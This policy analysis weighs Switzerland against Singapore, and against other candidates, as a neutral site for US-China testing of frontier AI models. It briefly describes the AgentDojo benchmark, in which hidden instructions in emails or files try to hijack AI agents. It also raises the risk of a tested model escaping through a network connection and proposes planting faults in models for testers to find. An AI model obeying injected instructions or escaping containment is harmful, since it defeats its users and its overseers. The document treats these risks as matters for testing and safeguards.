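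Switzerland can obey the law of neutrality and still lose a country's trust. The law allows economic sanctions, and Switzerland adopted most of the EU's sanctions on Russia within days of the 2022 invasion. It followed the military rules, and even refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. But Russia listed Switzerland as an "unfriendly" country. In August 2022, Russia rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow because it said Switzerland was no longer neutral.

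Beijing has had less reason than Moscow to complain about Switzerland so far. Switzerland did not adopt the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang, and it has had a free trade agreement with China since 2014. Switzerland and Singapore both imposed sanctions on Russia, so Beijing could not use that precedent to prefer one host over the other.

### The neutrality vote of September 2026

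On September 27, 2026, Swiss voters rejected a stricter definition of neutrality. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, the proposal would have amended the constitution to bar Switzerland from cooperating with a military alliance unless it was attacked or about to be attacked. It would also have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on countries at war, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions.

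The proposal came from the campaign group Pro Suisse and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party. It lost in every canton, with 70.1% of voters against it and turnout of about 47%, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the country would remain neutral. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports his view that Switzerland can still decide on sanctions case by case and work with partners on security without joining an alliance.

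The vote therefore left the law as it was. A yes would have made Switzerland more predictable for Beijing, because Switzerland could not have joined Western sanctions during a war over Taiwan without UN approval, which China can veto. Switzerland can still join such sanctions, which Washington would probably prefer. The result makes little difference for AI testing, though, because the proposal covered only sanctions on countries at war. If it had passed, Switzerland could still have copied American limits on chips or models in peacetime.

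### Crypto AG

Over the years, more than 120 countries bought machines from Crypto AG, a company based near Zug, to encrypt diplomatic and military messages, partly because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and had it sell many customers machines with weakened encryption, so that the two agencies could read the messages. The Germans left the partnership in the 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. Journalists from the Washington Post and from German and Swiss television revealed the full story in February 2020.

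That November, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 who was behind the company, and had later used that knowledge to gather intelligence itself. The service did not tell government ministers until 2019. The inquiry concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company had done.

The Crypto AG affair gives Beijing a specific reason to doubt a Swiss test site. China was never a customer of the company, but its officials know the story. The machines came from a respectable company in a neutral country, and experts who examined them could easily miss the weakness because it lay in the design of the encryption. Chinese officials could suspect a sealed computer in Zurich with American chips of having a similar hidden weakness. Swiss ministers could promise in good faith that nobody was spying and be wrong,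 as their predecessors would have been.

Singapore has been linked to foreign spying too. In 2013 Australian newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the American contractor Edward Snowden, that Singapore's intelligence service had helped Australia tap an undersea cable. The United States and China would want to inspect the equipment themselves in either country, but the Crypto AG affair makes it harder for Switzerland to ask them to skip those checks.

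### Dependence on American technology

Switzerland also depends on foreign computing. *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that the country has spent millions to reduce its reliance on American technology companies, but that many people consider real independence out of reach. In 2021 the federal government chose Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Alibaba to provide it with cloud services. The first four are American, and Alibaba is a Chinese company that might have models in the test.

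American cloud companies create a legal risk as well. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if the data is in another country. The programme for C4DT's *AI Sovereignty*, a conference at the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, includes the questions of what that law means for Swiss public bodies and how they could limit their exposure. A test site could limit this risk fairly easily, because it needs only one guarded machine. The host can own that machine outright, so no American cloud company would have the data to hand over.

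Chips are harder to replace. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration left Switzerland off the list of close allies it planned to exempt from new limits on AI chips. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* described the plan as a threat to choke the country's supply. The Trump administration never enforced those limits, and its own chip rule of November 2026 does not name Switzerland, so for now the Swiss government could buy chips for a test site without the licence that Singapore's government would need.

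Washington has other ways to put pressure on Switzerland. In August 2025 it imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, almost four times the rate it had set for Singapore, and it didn't agree to lower the tariff to 15% until November. But Switzerland sells about half its exports to the EU, and trade makes up a much smaller share of its economy than of Singapore's. It would probably suffer less than Singapore if Washington or Beijing punished it for an unwelcome test result.

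### What Switzerland can already do

Switzerland is strong in AI research and has several useful assets for testing, although they belong mainly to universities. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich, a federal institute of technology, published AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions in emails or files can hijack an AI agent. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. The American government institute that later became CAISI adapted it in January 2025 to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

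ETH Zurich also runs Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so a model that takes up 1,000 gigabytes would need at least 11 of them, or about 0.1% of the machine. Computing power should not limit a Swiss tester. But researchers share Alps over the internet, which makes it a poor place for secret weights or a model that might try to escape. A host would do better to use Alps for practice with public models and buy a separate machine for the secret ones.

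Switzerland also used Alps to train its own language model, Apertus. ETH Zurich, its sister institute EPFL in Lausanne, and the supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training data and training code, whereas most open-weight developers publish only the weights. Swissinfo reports more than a million downloads and quotes an expert who values Apertus partly because thousands of Swiss engineers can learn how to build such a model.

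Apertus is well behind the frontier. Training takes roughly six computing operations per parameter for each token of text, and the larger version learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations.

Training Apertus took about a sixteenth of the 10^26 operations at which the Biden administration's unenforced rule would have begun to control a closed model's weights. The team that trained it understands how models work, but may not have seen one run a long cyberattack.

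Apertus could still be useful in a US-China exercise with planted faults, because it belongs to neither side. Testers could search its published training data to check whether the model had already seen their questions. At two bytes per parameter, the larger version takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it would fit on a single Nvidia B200 chip and a double-blind session would be easy to set up.

Switzerland's main gap is in government. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* describes a network through which federal staff share experience of AI, and a contact point for the administration that opened in February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026* says the government also planned to consider expanding a federal AI coordination office that year. These are all coordinating roles, and none is equivalent to Britain's institute. A non-profit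 institute in Zug does relevant work testing the cybersecurity of digital products, but there is no public record of it testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

Switzerland also isn't a member of the international testing network that Singapore belongs to. Money and political will could close much of this gap. Britain began building its testing team in 2023 and, with a large budget and the prime minister's support, was examining an unreleased Anthropic model by mid-2024. A similar Swiss effort might take one or two years, and could recruit in Zurich, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and Huawei has a research centre. Recruits from any of these companies would need to declare their ties.

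### Does the Geneva summit include testing?

Switzerland will host the fifth international AI summit, themed "Bridging Innovation and Trust", at Geneva's Palexpo centre on June 21 and 22, 2027. OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, to use AI for prosperity and progress and to promote its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. The environment and communications ministry leads the preparations.

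Neither OFCOM's page nor the government's announcement mentions testing models. The government expects the summit's main event to cost around 6 million francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That money is for a conference and wouldn't also cover a test site.

For Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, the summit's most important aim is to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Rösti also wants the summit to contribute to international cooperation, since no country can settle the open questions about AI rules on its own. The two aims could conflict if Switzerland offered to test the models of companies it hoped to attract, and Singapore has the same problem.

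Gerhard Andrey, a Swiss member of parliament, argued in November that the summit must produce results and not just a nice group photo (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*). ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) found that participants in its consultation were frustrated by summits that announce principles and don't carry them out. They asked for practical products such as audit templates and pilot projects.

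A small test could meet that demand. American, Chinese and Singaporean teams could each look for planted faults in copies of Apertus before the summit, then compare their methods in Geneva. The government invites outside groups to hold events before the summit under the name "Road to Geneva", and the test could be one of these events. Organisers would have to move quickly because the summit is less than seven months away.

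Earlier summits show that these meetings can lead to testing. At the first, in Britain in November 2023, several governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models before release. Singapore and the United States joined the agreement. China attended the summit and signed its general declaration but did not join the testing agreement.

### What does Geneva's experience of hosting add?

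Geneva is a familiar and convenient place for American and Chinese officials to meet. They held their first government talks on AI there in May 2024. Before the talks, an American official said the purpose was communication, not cooperation, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva to host US-China talks on the risks of AI*. No second round there was announced. If the talks achieved little because the delegations had come to discuss different things, a better venue would not have helped.

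The trade talks of May 2025 went better. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who now lead the AI dialogue, met in Geneva and agreed to cut most of their new tariffs for 90 days. Within weeks each government was accusing the other of breaking the deal. Later rounds took place in London, Stockholm and Madrid, so although the two men know that Geneva works as a venue, they evidently don't depend on it.

Geneva has more experience than Singapore in hosting permanent international organisations. A Swiss law in force since 2008 lets the government protect such bodies and their premises from Swiss police and courts, including some bodies that were not created by treaty. Gavi, an alliance of governments, companies and charities that buys vaccines, received this protection in 2009. A test site could be set up the same way, with the American and Chinese governments and some developers on its board. Singapore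 also has a law on immunities, and it hosts the secretariat of APEC, an economic forum that includes the United States and China.

CERN, on Geneva's border with France, is the best local example of rivals doing technical work together. American and Chinese physicists have worked on the same experiments there for decades. But CERN publishes its results and avoids military work, so it has had little reason to keep one country's secrets from another. Its Swiss location also did not prevent it from ending its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

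Switzerland's position on AI isn't entirely neutral. In July 2026, thousands of people from more than 170 countries came to Geneva for the UN's first global dialogue on governing AI. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Rösti spoke there for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. He called for AI firmly based on human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance. China, which is not a member, could take that as criticism. The United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the coalition.

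Swissinfo's *Why China's approach to AI intrigues Switzerland* describes a Swiss ambition, much like Singapore's, to be a bridge between East and West in AI. Nicolas Ramseier, who heads the Geneva Centre for Neutrality, told the Swiss news agency that growing mistrust increases the demand for neutral places. He also admitted that it is becoming harder to get others to accept a neutral position.

### Other candidates

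In a draft letter to 35 countries, the US State Department says they cannot belong to both the American and the Chinese AI coalitions. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The American coalition, Pax Silica, deals with supply chains for AI, chips and minerals. Singapore, unlike Switzerland, was among its first signatories in December 2025. Signing gives Beijing another reason to object to Singapore as a host, although it does not stop Singapore from testing models fairly.

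The four qualities that matter most in a host are skill, legal protection, independence and acceptability. Skill means experience of testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. Legal protection means how well the host could shield a site and its contents. Independence means freedom from American and Chinese interests and pressure. Acceptability depends on the less willing of the two governments, because either can usually keep its own country's unreleased models out of a test. The ratings in the table are judgements.

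| Candidate | Skill | Legal protection | Independence | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | High | Medium | Low | Low in Beijing |
| South Korea | Medium | Medium | Low | Low in Beijing |
| United Arab Emirates | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| UN body | Low | High | Medium | Low in Washington |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Low | Low | Low | Low in Washington |
| Non-profit evaluators | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

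**The United Kingdom** has the most experienced government AI tester outside the United States and China, but it shares intelligence closely with the United States and has tested a Chinese model jointly with CAISI. It would be more useful as one of several testers than as the host.

**South Korea** has an AI safety institute that built its own half of a joint test with Singapore. But it is an American treaty ally, hosts about 28,500 American troops and belongs to Pax Silica. After it agreed to host an American missile defence system in 2016, China restricted tourism and put pressure on South Korean businesses. South Korea would have good reason to fear a similar response if a Chinese model did badly in its tests.

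**The United Arab Emirates** has money, energy and large computing projects, and Washington has recently given it easier access to chips. It is set to host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). It also belongs to BRICS, which includes China. But a state-backed Abu Dhabi fund has invested in OpenAI, and the country's best-known AI company, G42, gave up Chinese equipment to win American partners. There is little public evidence that a state body there can test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

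A UN body would have the best legal protection, since the United States and China have both joined the treaty that makes UN premises immune from local police, but it would have to build a testing team from nothing. The UN's new scientific panel on AI reviews evidence but does not run tests, and the United States voted against the appointment of its members in February 2026.

China proposed the **World AI Cooperation Organization** in 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and Xi launched it in July 2026. Stanciuc reports that Kazakhstan was then the only country in both the organization and Pax Silica. Washington would not send an unreleased American model to a Chinese-led body, and would distrust its tests of Chinese models. The organization might still help by getting Chinese developers used to common test methods.

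**Non-profit evaluators** need no host government. METR in California and Apollo Research in London have tested leading American models. Concordia AI in Beijing publishes risk assessments of models from several countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) calls for independent evaluators beyond the government institutes. A non-profit can publish an unwelcome finding without risking its country's trade, but many depend on developers for access and on a few donors for money.

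These evaluators are still subject to their home countries' laws, including American export controls for METR and possibly Chinese travel limits for Concordia's staff. Moving the legal headquarters to Switzerland helps only partly. RISC-V International, which maintains an open chip-design standard used by both American and Chinese companies, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members feared trade restrictions. Three years later, American lawmakers still urged their government to limit Americans' work on the standard with China. An unreleased model would be a much easier target for export controls than a public standard.

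### Singapore and Switzerland side by side

On the same scale, neither country is clearly ahead overall.

| | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Medium: a state institute with experience of joint exercises and a double-blind trial, but no published tests for cyberattack or weapons abilities | Low in government, though its universities are strong in AI security and have trained a model |
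| Legal protection | Medium: it can grant immunity, but has no long tradition of neutrality and needs a licence for government AI chips | High: permanent neutrality, a flexible law on international bodies and no special chip restriction |
| Independence | Medium: American forces use its bases, and it is highly exposed to both economies | Medium: no foreign bases and less exposure to trade, but Crypto AG and reliance on American technology count against it |
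| Acceptability | Medium: close to both sides, but Washington worries about chips and Beijing about military ties | Medium: acceptable for talks, but neither side has seen it test a model |

Each country also has money at stake. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, jointly led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, while its state investor Temasek has held shares in Alibaba and Tencent. The Swiss central bank owns billions of dollars of shares in American companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, but it mostly follows market indexes, so its holdings are less troubling than a deliberate investment in one developer. Either host should publish its holdings before it tests a company's model.

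Geography favours Singapore in some ways. Its institute already works in Mandarin, Chinese companies have staff there, and Chinese citizens can visit without a visa. But CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports that both powers are increasingly looking for AI partners in South-East Asia. That competition may make it harder for Singapore to look impartial than for a host in Europe. Some Swiss officials also already know what hosting a contested test can involve, because Russia involved chemical tests by Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory in a public dispute.

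If the two governments wanted to start with public models, they should choose Singapore, because its testers could begin at once. If they wanted a permanent building for secret models, Switzerland would be slightly better, because it can offer stronger legal protection and a Chinese developer would not have to send its weights to a country where American forces are based. That advantage would disappear if the Swiss let American companies run the site.

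### One country's site, several countries' testers

Singapore and Switzerland could share the job. Switzerland could provide the building, the guards and the machine, while teams from several countries supplied the expertise. Singapore's institute could lead the tests, with one team from CAISI, one from a Chinese laboratory and perhaps one from a country such as Brazil. Each team would use the machine in turn and take away only the agreed results. The site's Swiss operator would control entry and keep the records, but have no say in the score.

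Using testing teams from several countries would reduce the blame that falls on any one of them. If three teams found that a Chinese model could attack a power grid, Beijing would find it hard to punish Singapore alone, and a nervous host would have more difficulty softening the finding. Switzerland would not need to spend years building a national testing institute before the first session.

More teams are also more likely to find a dangerous ability. If each team has a 60% chance of finding it and works independently, three teams would all miss it only about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). The real benefit would be smaller, since teams often use the same software and think of the same tricks. They should develop their methods separately and compare them only after recording their scores.

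However, extra people make leaks more likely. If each team had a 2% chance of leaking something important, three teams would have about a 6% chance of at least one leak. The host could give only one or two teams deep access to a secret model and let the others check the logs and scoring. For an open-weight model, every team could have full access.

The legal work would also grow, because each tester's nationality could bring its own export conditions and travel permits. The two hosts might blame each other for a failure, for example if a model escaped because a Singaporean team had opened a network connection on a Swiss machine. The agreement should therefore let the site operator stop any test at once, and make one named person responsible for each session.

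Another option would be two sites with the same equipment, one in Singapore and one in Switzerland. Each could repeat the other's tests of public models, and if Washington or Beijing cut off one site, the other could continue testing. For unreleased models, however, a single site with visiting teams would be safer than keeping copies of the weights at both.
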